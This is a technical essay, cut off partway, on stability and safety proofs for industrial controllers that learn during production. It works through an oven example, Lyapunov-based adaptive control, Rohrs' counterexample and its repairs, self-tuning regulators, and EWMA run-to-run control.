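# Stability and safety guarantees for controllers that keep learning during production

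## How a learning controller works and what a stability guarantee says

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical process and adjusts it to keep some quantity, such as a temperature or a flow, near a chosen value. Most industrial controllers run on settings that an engineer picked at start-up. A learning controller uses an algorithm to derive some of its settings from data, and some learning controllers keep doing so while the plant, the physical process under control, is making product. Since about 1960, control engineers have tried to prove in advance how such a controller and its plant will behave together. Their proofs mostly concern stability, which means that small disturbances cause only small deviations, and safety, which in this field usually has the narrow meaning that the plant stays within stated limits.

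### The closed loop

A controller is meant to hold an industrial oven at 200 °C. Once a minute, a sensor reads the temperature, and the controller compares the reading with 200 °C and sets the heater power, which affects the next reading. Because the plant (here, the oven) and the controller act on each other, they form a closed loop. This kind of feedback is the most prominent control scheme in continuous industrial processes, according to *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025).

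Near its target the oven roughly obeys

x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k)

where x(k) is the number of degrees above 200 at minute k, and u(k) is the heater power in kilowatts above or below the level that holds 200 °C. Let a = 0.9, so that an oven left alone loses a tenth of any excess each minute, and b = 0.5, so that an extra kilowatt adds half a degree. Over some months deposits build up on the heating surfaces (engineers call this fouling) and b sinks to 0.2. Then someone cleans the oven, and b is back at 0.5 the next morning.

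The simplest controller is u = −K·x, where x is the deviation from the target and u is the change in input. With a gain of K = 1 kW/°C, an oven that is 4 °C too hot gets 4 kW less heating power.

### PID, predictive control and reinforcement learning

That rule is the proportional part of a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. The integral part adds up past errors, which gives a fouled oven the extra steady power it needs, and the derivative part responds to the trend. Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design* cites a 2002 Honeywell survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals and pulp and paper, in which 98% of the basic controllers used PID. The PID formula cannot include a limit such as "never above 208 °C", so the engineer can only tune the controller and hope that the temperature stays below it, a drawback that *Optimizing Operation Recipes with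 Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) also notes.

Model predictive control (MPC) handles limits directly. At each step, a computer uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of commands that best meets the control objective while staying within every limit over a short horizon. It applies only the first command, takes a new measurement and plans again. The quality of the plan depends on the accuracy of the model, so much research on learning controllers is about learning the model.

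In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm finds a policy, a rule that maps measurements to commands, by trial and reward. The common model-free kind needs almost no prior knowledge of the plant, but *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) states that it needs a lot of data and carries no guarantee of its own. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the settings in which RL and control engineering developed. RL researchers worked on simulators that allow millions of trials and came to value benchmark scores, while control engineers worked on physical equipment and came to expect a certificate, a mathematical proof of stability or safety.

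### The layers of a plant

A factory arranges its controllers in layers. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement in the chemical industry. The top layer computes the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. A supervisory layer, usually MPC, steers the plant towards that point, and a regulatory layer below it, typically PID, moves the valves and heaters within seconds. Learning can be added to any of these layers.

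Alarms and interlocks are separate from that chain. An alarm works only if somebody responds to it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, guidance from the British safety regulator, rates a low-integrity alarm function as cutting risk by a factor of up to ten if the operator takes the right action. An interlock acts without an operator. In the simulated chemical plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the basic controllers act every 36 seconds, and the interlock halts everything if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, whatever the controllers command.

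A learner may be allowed to move only setpoints, the target values of the basic loops, and only within an approved range. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents operating a simulated chemical process, warns that limits on a setpoint do not guarantee that the process stays within safe limits on its way there.

### Why plants need adaptation, and how often

A controller may need to change because equipment fouls, cutting tools wear, feedstock varies between deliveries, or cooling water is warmer in summer than in winter. Old records then no longer describe the plant, and new experiments often require halting production. Himmel and colleagues point out that this is hard to afford in bulk chemicals, where margins are thin.

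*Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2024) describes a phosphate-drying furnace in Morocco. The furnace took in 100 to 240 tonnes of raw material an hour, with a moisture content of 7 to 20%, and had to dry it to about 1.5%. An adaptive controller regulated the furnace significantly better than a standard PID controller and used less fuel.

Even when conditions vary, however, a fixed controller may be good enough. In a simulation in the same book, the plant's natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. An ordinary fixed controller then performs badly. A robust controller, which is a fixed controller designed with a safety margin, still performs acceptably and is only slightly slower under normal conditions. An adaptive controller recovers the original performance after a transition, but a small, fast oscillation remains because its model omits part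 of the plant's dynamics. Filtering removes the oscillation but slows the adaptation. Landau and colleagues conclude that engineers should design a robust controller first and then consider adding adaptation, which seems right for the oven too.

A controller can change at three speeds:

- Within a run, it updates its settings from live data while product is in the oven. This is online adaptation.
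- Between runs, it keeps its settings for a whole batch, and an algorithm revises them from that batch's data before the next one starts.
- Between released versions, it is a frozen controller: engineers retrain it away from the plant, test it, and install the result as a new version.

Some controllers look adaptive but belong with the frozen ones, because they only switch between stored settings that stay fixed during production. Landau and colleagues describe a French galvanising line where engineers stored controllers for nine operating regions in a table. The system picks one according to the speed of the steel strip and its distance from the air jets that remove excess zinc. The line used 3% less zinc on average.

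### Proving that the oven is stable

Schoellig and colleagues give the standard definitions. An operating point is stable if a plant that starts close to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if the deviation also shrinks to zero. The usual way to prove either is to find a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else. The point is stable if V never rises, and asymptotically stable if V falls at every step until the plant reaches the point.

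For the oven, put u = −K·x into the model:

x(k+1) = (a − bK)·x(k)

Choose V = x². Then

V(k+1) − V(k) = [(a − bK)² − 1]·x(k)²

and the right-hand side is negative for every x other than zero exactly when a − bK lies between −1 and 1. With K = 1 and a clean oven, a − bK = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so V shrinks to 16% of its value each minute. That completes the proof. It covers every starting temperature for which the model holds, without anyone simulating a single run.

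| Oven | Gain K | a − bK | Error over four readings, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (b = 0.5) | 1 | 0.4 | 4, 1.6, 0.64, 0.26 |
| Fouled (b = 0.2) | 1 | 0.7 | 4, 2.8, 1.96, 1.37 |
| Fouled (b = 0.2) | 4 | 0.1 | 4, 0.4, 0.04, 0.004 |
| Just cleaned (b = 0.5) | 4 | −1.1 | 4, −4.4, 4.84, −5.32 |

A gain of 1 is stable at every stage of fouling, and the same V proves it for every b from 0.2 to 0.5, but the controller becomes sluggish as the oven fouls. An engineer or an algorithm might therefore raise the gain to 4, which works very well on the fouled oven but makes V grow by 21% a minute after the oven is cleaned.

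Real ovens also suffer disturbances, such as a cold load or an open door. Suppose these shift the temperature by at most 3 °C in any minute. The error no longer goes to zero, but it obeys

|x(k)| ≤ |a − bK|^k · |x(0)| + 3 / (1 − |a − bK|)

The first term is what remains of the starting error, and it decays to zero. The second term persists and sets the ultimate bound, the limit within which the error eventually stays (strictly, within the bound plus an arbitrarily small margin). For K = 1, the bound is 5 °C in the clean oven and 10 °C in the fouled one. Most guarantees for real plants likewise allow a residual error that depends on the size of the disturbance.

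V is easy to find for the oven, but there is no general method for finding it for a nonlinear plant. Vernade and colleagues describe the construction as hard work that takes skill and experience. Stability in this long-run sense matters less for some plants, such as batch processes, which end after a finite time. Himmel and colleagues note that designers of batch processes usually care more about following a temperature profile or reaching a final value.

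### Staying within the limits

Suppose the product scorches above 208 °C. The safe set is the set of plant states that satisfy every stated limit, here x ≤ 8. Even if the oven is in the safe set now, the next disturbance may push it out. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If an invariant set lies wholly within the safe set, a plant that starts in the invariant set never breaks a limit.

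For the clean oven with K = 1, the band from −8 to 8 °C is invariant, because an error at its edge can be followed by an error of at most 0.4 × 8 + 3 = 6.2 °C. For the fouled oven, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 8 + 3 = 8.6 °C, which is outside the band, and a series of unlucky disturbances would push the error towards 10 °C. The safety guarantee fails when b falls below 0.275, although the stability proof holds throughout the decline in b.

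Even without disturbances, a stable loop can break a limit, so an engineer who needs a loop to be stable and stay within its limits has to prove both. Set K = 3 on the clean oven, so that a − bK = −0.6, and start at 185 °C. The error goes from −15 to +9, then −5.4, then +3.2. V falls at every step, as asymptotic stability requires, but after one minute the product is at 209 °C, above the 208 °C limit, and scorched. Conversely, a kitchen oven whose on-off thermostat heats it to 204 °C, switches off until it cools to 196 °C, and then heats it again never settles, but it stays within the limit.

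### What the guarantee assumes

Every result above is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. The oven proofs assume that the temperature obeys the one-line model, that b stays between 0.2 and 0.5, that no disturbance exceeds 3 °C a minute, that the sensor reads correctly and that the heater can deliver what the controller commands. With a two-minute delay between heater and sensor, none of these proofs would apply. Schoellig and colleagues note that, across the field, results for a known model, for bounded errors and for random errors each hold only under their own assumptions.

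Adaptive control also assumes that, for every set of values the plant's parameters may take, some controller with the chosen fixed structure can meet the specification. Landau and colleagues call this its fundamental hypothesis. The adaptation only searches for the right values of K, so it cannot succeed if none exist. They write that, in practice, designers often add a monitoring level above the adaptation that determines whether conditions are right for it to operate.

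### When the settings become part of the state

K has been fixed so far, but a learning controller could estimate b from live data and set K to 0.5 divided by the estimate, so that a − bK = 0.4 with the estimate in place of b. According to Landau and colleagues, most rules for updating an estimate add to the old value the product of a gain, a measurement and the prediction error.

Suppose the oven has fouled to b = 0.2, the estimate is still 0.5, and the oven is 4 °C too hot. The controller cuts 4 kW and predicts an error of 1.6 °C a minute later. The measured error is 2.8 °C, so the prediction was 1.2 °C too low. With an adaptation gain of 0.02, the estimate moves by 0.02 × (−4) × 1.2, from 0.5 to about 0.40, and K rises to 1.24. A minute later the estimate is about 0.36. It then stalls near 0.32, still well above the true value of 0.2, because the temperature is back on target and the heater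 corrections have become too small to improve the estimate further. Finding the true value would require persistent excitation, which means that the input always varies enough to identify the unknown parameters. The oven is under control without it, and Vernade and colleagues count it among the achievements of adaptive control that many schemes reach their target without ever identifying the plant.

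If the same oven starts 15 °C too hot, the controller cuts 15 kW and predicts an error of 6 °C, but the sensor measures 10.5 °C. The correction is 0.02 × (−15) × 4.5 = −1.35, which takes the estimate from 0.5 to −0.85. This makes K negative, so the controller adds 6 kW to an oven that is still 10.5 °C too hot. If K had stayed at 1, the temperature would have settled.

The oven is the same in both cases. The proof with V = x² does not cover the second case because it requires K to be constant, and K now depends on past measurements. The full state of the loop consists of the temperature and the estimate, which are multiplied together in the equations, so the loop is nonlinear even though the oven is linear. Checking each value of K separately is not enough, because in plants with several state variables, switching between gains that would each keep the loop stable if held constant can make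 it unstable.

The classical remedy is a Lyapunov function for the whole state. Vernade and colleagues present a version for model reference adaptive control, where the plant has to follow a reference model. In it, V is the squared tracking error plus a weighted squared distance between the current parameters and the ideal ones. The designer picks the update rule that makes V fall. The ideal parameters cancel out of that rule, so the designer doesn't need to know them. For a controller that works in discrete steps, the proof typically also requires a small adaptation gain, a correction scaled down when signals are large, or fixed bounds on the parameters. Any of these, suitably chosen, would have prevented the wrong turn at 15 °C.

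### Six positions

Engineers can agree on all of this mathematics and still disagree about what a plant should allow. Six positions cover most of the ground:

- Prove that the adaptation rule itself is stable, and let the controller adapt at every step.
- Adapt only between production runs, so that the settings stand still while product is being made.
- Let the controller learn during production, but only as far as measured bounds on the model's error keep the worst case within limits.
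- Build stability into reinforcement learning, so that training can produce only policies that come with a proof.
- Leave the learner free and put a separate safety layer around it, such as a safety filter that checks each command before it reaches the plant.
- Freeze the controller during production, and change it only by releasing a new, tested version.

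## The case for proving the adaptation rule stable

The oven's update rule pushed the estimate from 0.5 to −0.85 in a single minute, and nothing in the rule limited such jumps. In adaptive control, the tradition of Kumpati Narendra, Karl Johan Åström, Brian Anderson and Anuradha Annaswamy, designers avoid that danger by deriving the rule from a Lyapunov proof that covers the plant and learner together.

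Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the priorities of adaptive control as stability first, estimation of the unknown parameters second and optimisation last. They point out that most of its guarantees hold from any starting condition, and that the controller needs no training, exploration or simulation before it starts operating. Provided the assumptions hold, no other kind of learning controller offers quite this combination.

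### The MIT rule

The field began with aircraft, whose dynamics change with speed and altitude. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what engineers now call the MIT rule. It uses a reference model, a simulated system that responds to commands as the designer would like the plant to respond. The error e is the plant's output minus the model's output, and the rule moves each controller setting θ in the direction that reduces e²:

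dθ/dt = −γ·e·∂e/∂θ

γ is the adaptation gain, which sets the speed of learning. The rule is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The formula for ∂e/∂θ treats θ as constant even though θ is changing, and a step that reduces the error now may still destabilise the loop. Both e and ∂e/∂θ also grow with the size of the command, so the correction grows with the square of the command, and a γ that works for gentle manoeuvres can make learning far too fast during violent ones.

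Bernhardsson and Åström, in lecture slides on adaptive control, describe a "brave period" in the field, when engineers had an idea, hacked a system together and flew it. Some flight tests ended in disaster. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the adaptation rule can become unstable, especially when the adjustment lags well behind the measured error.

### A rule that comes out of the proof

The remedy was to derive the rule from a Lyapunov function. Bernhardsson and Åström work through the simplest case, a first-order plant with unknown a and b:

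dy/dt = −a·y + b·u

The designer knows only that b is positive. The reference model, which responds to the command r, is

dyₘ/dt = −aₘ·yₘ + bₘ·r

with aₘ positive, and the controller is u = θ₁·r − θ₂·y. If the designer knew a and b, the settings θ₁ = bₘ/b and θ₂ = (aₘ − a)/b would make the plant behave exactly like the model. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives the error equation:

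de/dt = −aₘ·e − (bθ₂ + a − aₘ)·y + (bθ₁ − bₘ)·r

Both brackets are zero at the ideal settings, so they measure how wrong the current settings are. The Lyapunov function adds their squares to the squared tracking error:

V = ½·[e² + (bθ₂ + a − aₘ)²/(bγ) + (bθ₁ − bₘ)²/(bγ)]

Differentiating V and inserting the error equation gives

dV/dt = −aₘ·e² + (1/γ)(bθ₂ + a − aₘ)(dθ₂/dt − γ·y·e) + (1/γ)(bθ₁ − bₘ)(dθ₁/dt + γ·r·e)

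The brackets that contain a and b are unknown, but the designer chooses dθ₁/dt and dθ₂/dt and can make the factors next to those brackets zero:

dθ₁/dt = −γ·r·e and dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e

What remains is dV/dt = −aₘ·e².

Since V never rises, the error e and both settings stay bounded. Integrating the last equation shows that the integral of e² over all time is at most V(0)/aₘ. If the command is bounded, the rate of change of e is also bounded, and together with the finite integral this means that e tends to zero. These results hold for every positive γ.

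However, the settings may not reach their ideal values. In the slides' example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and aₘ = bₘ = 2, so the ideal settings are θ₁ = 4 and θ₂ = 2. Under a constant command, any stable pair with θ₁ − θ₂ = 2 holds the output on target, and the adaptation stops at the first such pair it reaches. It is guaranteed to reach the ideal pair only under persistent excitation.

For this plant, the usual form of the MIT rule differs from the proven rule only in passing r and y through a smoothing filter before multiplying them by e. The small lag this adds prevents the cancellation, so the proof no longer applies.

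The same construction works for plants of higher order, but the designer has to know more. In what Landau and colleagues call the ideal case, the designer knows the delay, upper limits on the order of the plant's equations, and the sign of the input's effect. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that the plant's zeros must be stable, which roughly means that no hidden part of the plant may grow without bound while the output looks perfect. They also explain how a plant with more lag between input and output needs a more elaborate update rule. General proofs of this kind appeared around 1980.

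### Rohrs' counterexample

No real plant matches its model at every frequency. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated what happens to a proven algorithm when the mismatch is small. In control notation, where s stands for differentiation, their nominal plant was 2/(s+1), which is the first-order plant above with a = 1 and b = 2. The simulated plant also had a fast part that the algorithm's design ignored:

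2/(s+1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The extra factor is a well-damped lag about fifteen times faster than the nominal plant, and most engineers would leave it out of a model. The reference model was 3/(s+3). The controller was u = k_r·r + k_y·y, with k_r starting at 1.14 and k_y at −0.65, and both adaptation gains were 1. With k_r and k_y frozen at their starting values, the loop is stable, and it would remain stable for any fixed k_y down to about −17.

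| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | Stable in the simulation |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3 | Output seems to settle, k_y drifts, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, the controlled plant lags by 180°, so a correction reinforces the error. An engineer can keep such frequencies out of the command, but the drift in the last two rows is harder to avoid. The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and accumulates the product. When the error and the signal contain the same oscillation, the product usually has a non-zero average, so the sum grows for as long as the oscillation lasts.

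The oven shows this in one line. In continuous time it roughly obeys dy/dt = −0.1·y + 0.5·u, with time in minutes. If the reference model has aₘ = 0.5, the ideal θ₂ is 0.8. While the oven is simply holding its temperature, r and yₘ are both zero, so e = y and the update rule becomes

dθ₂/dt = γ·y²

The right-hand side is never negative, so θ₂ can never decrease. Suppose the measured temperature keeps fluctuating by about half a degree, so y² averages 0.25, and let γ = 0.01. Then θ₂ rises by 0.15 an hour. With a two-minute delay between heater and sensor, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 1.7. Starting from the ideal 0.8, the controller reaches that gain in six hours, and the temperature chart looks normal for most of that time.

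A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that, for a constant disturbance, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining at the output, so halving the remainder quadruples the time. They concluded that the existing algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

The first version of the work, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982), reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic pointed out errors in the simulations, and the corrected runs used the much larger disturbances in the table. The correction makes the example less alarming but does not invalidate the mechanism.

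### Repairs and what they cost

Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the drift to integrator wind-up, in which the integral part of a PID controller keeps accumulating an error it cannot remove. Most repairs change the update rule so that the sum cannot grow forever. The alternative is to keep the rule and excite the plant strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance.

**Normalisation** divides each correction by the size of the signals that produced it. For the estimate of b in the discrete oven, the rule becomes

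new estimate = old estimate + u·(prediction error)/(1 + u²)

In the case that went wrong, the heater correction was −15 kW and the prediction error 4.5 °C. The estimate now moves from 0.5 to 0.20, almost exactly the true value. Annaswamy and Fradkov state the general result that, without noise, such a rule never takes the estimate further from the true value than it was at the start. This does not hold when there are disturbances. With a correction of −1 kW and a disturbance of 3 °C, the estimate can still move by 1.5, which is enough to give it the wrong sign.

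**A dead zone** switches the learning off when the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it:

dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e if |e| > η, and 0 otherwise

The designer has to know the size of the disturbance and accept errors up to about η. The oven's disturbances reach 3 °C, so the learner would ignore prediction errors below 3 °C. After fouling, the estimate of b is wrong by 0.3, so it takes a heater correction of 10 kW to produce a 3 °C prediction error, unless a disturbance adds to the error. With K = 1, the oven has to be 10 °C off target before the learner adapts at all.

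**Projection** keeps the parameters inside a range fixed in advance. When an update would carry a parameter out, the algorithm stops it at the edge. The designer knows that the oven's b lies between 0.2 and 0.5, so the estimate stays there too, and K = 0.5/estimate stays between 1 and 2.5. For every combination of true b and K in those ranges, a − bK lies between −0.35 and 0.7. The temperature error therefore obeys

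|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.7·|x(k)| + 3

whatever the learner does, and the ultimate bound is 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 °C. That is a real guarantee, but a fixed gain of 1 already came with the same one. A correct estimate would tighten the bound to 5 °C, but nothing in the proof says that the estimate becomes correct.

**The sigma-modification** adds a leak that pulls each setting back towards zero:

dθ₂/dt = γ·y·e − σ·θ₂

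and likewise for θ₁. Let a disturbance of at most v̄ act on dy/dt, and write θ* for the ideal settings. Then

dV/dt ≤ −½aₘ·e² − (bσ/2γ)·|θ − θ*|² + v̄²/(2aₘ) + (bσ/2γ)·|θ*|²

The two negative terms grow with the errors and the two positive terms are constant, so V must fall whenever the errors are large. This rules out drift, but V need not fall when the errors are small. The errors are therefore ultimately bounded but may not reach zero. The last term remains even without a disturbance. While an oven stays on target, its adapted gain slowly decays, and control loosens until an error drives the gain back up.

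**Switching among several models** is meant for sudden changes, such as the cleaning of the oven. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe Narendra and Balakrishnan's scheme of 1997, which runs several models side by side, picks the one with the smallest prediction error and then tunes it. The score of model i might be

Jᵢ(k) = eᵢ(k)² + λ·Jᵢ(k−1)

where eᵢ is its latest prediction error and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old errors fade. Suppose the oven has just been cleaned, is 4 °C too hot, and still runs at K = 2.5, so the heater power drops by 10 kW. The model of the fouled oven predicts an error of +1.6 °C a minute later and the model of the clean oven predicts −1.4 °C. The sensor reads −1.4 °C, and one reading is enough to switch. But a disturbance of more than 1.5 °C in that minute would favour the wrong model. A larger λ protects against such mistakes and slows the switch, and no value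 of λ helps if the plant resembles none of the models.

*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and calculates the projection limits for Rohrs' counterexample. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues had already used projection in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to remove an earlier restriction on the starting conditions of linear plants whose entire state the controller can measure. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* reports that a different, sampled-data algorithm stabilises Rohrs' plant and follows a sinusoidal command.

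Another answer is to leave the update rule alone and supervise it. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, first reproduced the instability with r = 2 and the disturbance 0.5 sin 8t. They then divided the range of each gain, from −50 to 50, into steps of 2, and added a supervisor that disqualifies a pair of gains if a weighted size of the plant's signals fails to shrink enough:

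size after the trial ≤ γ·(size before the trial) + allowance

where γ here is a fixed fraction below 1. If every pair fails, the supervisor readmits them all with a longer trial and a larger allowance. The proof needs no plant model, only one stabilising controller somewhere in the set and bounded disturbances. On Rohrs' plant, the supervisor found a stabilising pair after two switches. Michael Athans, who had helped to write the original counterexample, was one of the authors.

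Some product is lost because the supervisor can recognise a bad controller only by letting it run. Rosa and colleagues warn that if the signals grow fast and the trial is long, the loop may be stable in theory but useless in practice. They also note that clipping the gains might have worked here, but the limits must be narrow enough to prevent instability without being so narrow that they spoil performance.

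So the counterexample no longer disqualifies adaptive control, though it did change what the proofs guarantee. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with unmodelled dynamics and limits on states and inputs, the guarantees become non-global, meaning they no longer cover every starting condition. The global results that remain, such as those for projection, hold only for a restricted class of unmodelled dynamics. The plant engineer has to supply a bound on the disturbance, a range for the parameters or a limit on the unmodelled dynamics, and the proof no longer applies if that value is wrong.

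### A model is good only near the controller that produced it

In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, and sets out to explain the failures and how to avoid them. One of his explanations is not specific to any particular update rule. A model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so an algorithm that redesigns the controller from that model may choose one that makes the system unstable.

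The clean oven obeys x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + 0.5·u(k). While K = 1, the input is always −x, and the next error is 0.4·x(k) plus any disturbance. The model x(k+1) = 0.5·x(k) + 0.1·u(k) also gives 0.4·x(k) under that controller, so it fits every record perfectly, and collecting more data with K = 1 will never show that it is wrong. If the algorithm uses this model to compute the gain that removes an error in one step, it gets K = 5. On the real oven, a − bK is then −1.6, and the error grows by 60% a minute.

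Rohrs' plant has the same problem. At low gains its response looks like 2/(s+1), and a first-order model predicts that making k_y more negative is always safe. The real limit near −17 doesn't show up in the data until the gain gets close to it. This seems to mean that an adaptive controller should change its gains in small steps and identify the plant again after each one, which gives up much of the speed that made adaptation attractive.

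### Self-tuning regulators in process plants

Process industries mostly adopted a different design, the self-tuning regulator, which Åström and Wittenmark described in 1973. At each sample, it updates a model of the plant, usually by least squares, computes the controller that would be right if the model were exact, and applies that controller's command. The original aim was minimum variance, the smallest possible random variation in quantities such as paper thickness.

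Such a regulator can reach the right controller with the wrong model. Bernhardsson and Åström give the example

y(t+1) = 0.9·y(t) + 3·u(t) + e(t+1) − 0.3·e(t)

where e is now random noise. The best possible controller is u = −0.2·y, which leaves only the unpredictable part, y = e. The self-tuner in the example assumes that the input's coefficient is 1 when it is really 3, and it ignores the last noise term altogether. But least squares has a useful property here: if the estimate settles and the output stays bounded, successive outputs must end up uncorrelated. For this plant, only the minimum-variance controller achieves that.

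In the noise-free version of the stability theorem that Annaswamy and Fradkov present, the signals stay bounded and the tracking error goes to zero. The theorem requires that the plant's zeros be stable and that the designer know the plant's order and delay, the sign of the input's effect, and a lower bound on the size of that effect. Fouling can change the size of the effect, and slower flow through a pipe changes the delay, so these assumptions are routinely in doubt in process plants.

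Commercial adaptive controllers have existed for more than forty years. Annaswamy and Fradkov mention Novatune and Novamax, from the Swedish company ASEA, and the later BrainWave, which combines adaptation with MPC. They list applications including cement mills, glass furnaces, paper machines, chemical reactors and titanium oxide kilns. This is good evidence that adaptive controllers can run in production, but the survey includes no failure rates, and Annaswamy and Fradkov acknowledge that adaptive control has spread more slowly than MPC.

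The industrial controllers did not rely on the theorem alone, either. Bernhardsson and Åström close their slides with a reminder of "initialization, safety nets and guards". Typical guards stop the updates when the signals carry too little information or the valve is fully open, keep the estimates within a plausible range, and switch to a fallback controller if the output strays. Some of these guards cover cases that the proofs do not. For example, without enough excitation, a disturbance can cause bursting, a short period of large errors after a long quiet one.

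Theory also addresses actuators that reach their limits. The shortfall between the commanded heat and what the heater delivered is known, so the algorithm can subtract its effect from the error before learning from it. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the signals then stay bounded from any starting point if the plant is stable by itself, as the oven is. If the plant is unstable, they stay bounded only from starting points within a limited region.

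### Neural networks and recent theory

The cancellation in the Lyapunov proof works because the unknown parameters enter the equations linearly. A neural network keeps that property if only its output weights adapt:

f(x) ≈ w₁·φ₁(x) + … + wₙ·φₙ(x)

where the functions φ, computed by the hidden layers, stay fixed. The weights w then play the part of θ₁ and θ₂, and the proof treats whatever the network cannot represent as a disturbance. If the hidden layers adapt as well, a term remains in dV/dt that no update rule can cancel in general. Annaswamy and Fradkov report solutions for functions that are convex or concave in their parameters, and very few for networks with adapting hidden layers. They leave one case as an open problem: a network controller has had extensive training on one version of the plant, and then the plant changes in a way that nobody anticipated.

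*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for nonlinear plants as long as the part of the plant's behaviour that the network cannot represent stays below a threshold δ₀. It also explains that adding depth or width may reduce this approximation error but can make the network's output more sensitive to its inputs, which lowers δ₀. A larger network can therefore weaken the guarantee even if it models the plant more accurately.

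Other recent work seeks stronger results for the linear case. *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) obtains exponential stability, in which deviations shrink by at least a fixed proportion per unit of time, without persistent excitation. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) combines records from before start-up with live data to bring the parameters close to their ideal values. The paper stresses that this convergence does not by itself make the loop stable, and analyses the tracking error separately.

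Neither of these results keeps the oven below 208 °C while the controller learns. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the command so that the reference model and the plant both stay within the safe set. The first-order proof shows why this is possible. Without disturbances, V never rises, so the tracking error cannot exceed √(2·V(0)). V(0) depends on the unknown parameters, so the designer cannot compute it, but can find its largest possible value if those parameters lie in a known bounded set, as the 2025 paper assumes.

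Suppose the oven is cooling towards 200 °C and the reference model starts at the oven's temperature. If θ₂ starts at 1.4, midway between the ideal values for a clean and a fouled oven, and γ = 0.01, the error stays below 4.3 °C. The product then won't scorch as long as the reference model never goes above 203.7 °C. Raising γ to 0.1 cuts the error bound to about 1.4 °C, but with the plain update rule it also makes θ₂ drift ten times as fast.

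## The case for adapting between production runs

Normalisation, projection and the other repairs deal with settings that change while the plant is making product. Semiconductor and batch-process engineers mostly avoid this by fixing the recipe (the settings for one run) before the run starts, measuring the product when it ends, and correcting the recipe for the next run. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, describe this run-to-run control as widely accepted in chip factories, where many machines cannot measure a wafer while processing it.

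The controller does not change during a run, so the proof with V = x² still applies. Between runs the machine unloads one wafer and loads the next, and only the recipe and slow changes such as wear carry over. Switching from one stable gain to another at this point is therefore harmless, provided that every run starts from the same condition, which is not true if an oven is still hot from the last batch. The learning loop updates once per run and can treat the plant as a function from recipe to result. A person or a program also has time to check each new recipe. If the oven's estimate had jumped from 0.5 to −0.85 between batches, a simple range check would have stopped it.

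### The run-to-run stability condition

Suppose a machine deposits a film that should be 100 nm thick, and the recipe u is the deposition time. The thickness after run n is

y(n) = β·u(n) + c(n)

where β is the true gain, in nanometres per second, and c(n) is an offset that nobody can observe directly. The controller has a model with gain b and a running estimate ĉ of the offset. It picks the time that would hit the target T if the model were right:

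u(n) = (T − ĉ(n))/b

After the measurement, it updates the estimate:

ĉ(n+1) = λ·[y(n) − b·u(n)] + (1 − λ)·ĉ(n)

The term in brackets is the offset implied by the latest run, and the weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that run counts. The weights on older runs shrink exponentially, so this is called an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) controller. Wang and He call it the most common run-to-run controller in semiconductor manufacturing in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*.

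The control law makes b·u(n) + ĉ(n) equal to T, so the update just adds λ·[y(n) − T] to the old estimate. The next deposition time then changes by −λ·[y(n) − T]/b, and the next thickness by β times that. The thickness error E(n) = y(n) − T therefore obeys

E(n+1) = (1 − λβ/b)·E(n) + c(n+1) − c(n)

If the offset is constant, the last two terms cancel, and the error shrinks with every run exactly when λβ/b is between 0 and 2. The error in the estimate shrinks by the same factor. Wang and He credit this condition to Ingolfsson and Sachs (1993).

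With λ = 0.4 and a film that starts 10 nm too thick, the errors are:

| True gain ÷ model gain (β/b) | 1 − λβ/b | Error over four runs, nm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 10, 6, 3.6, 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 10, −2, 0.4, −0.08 |
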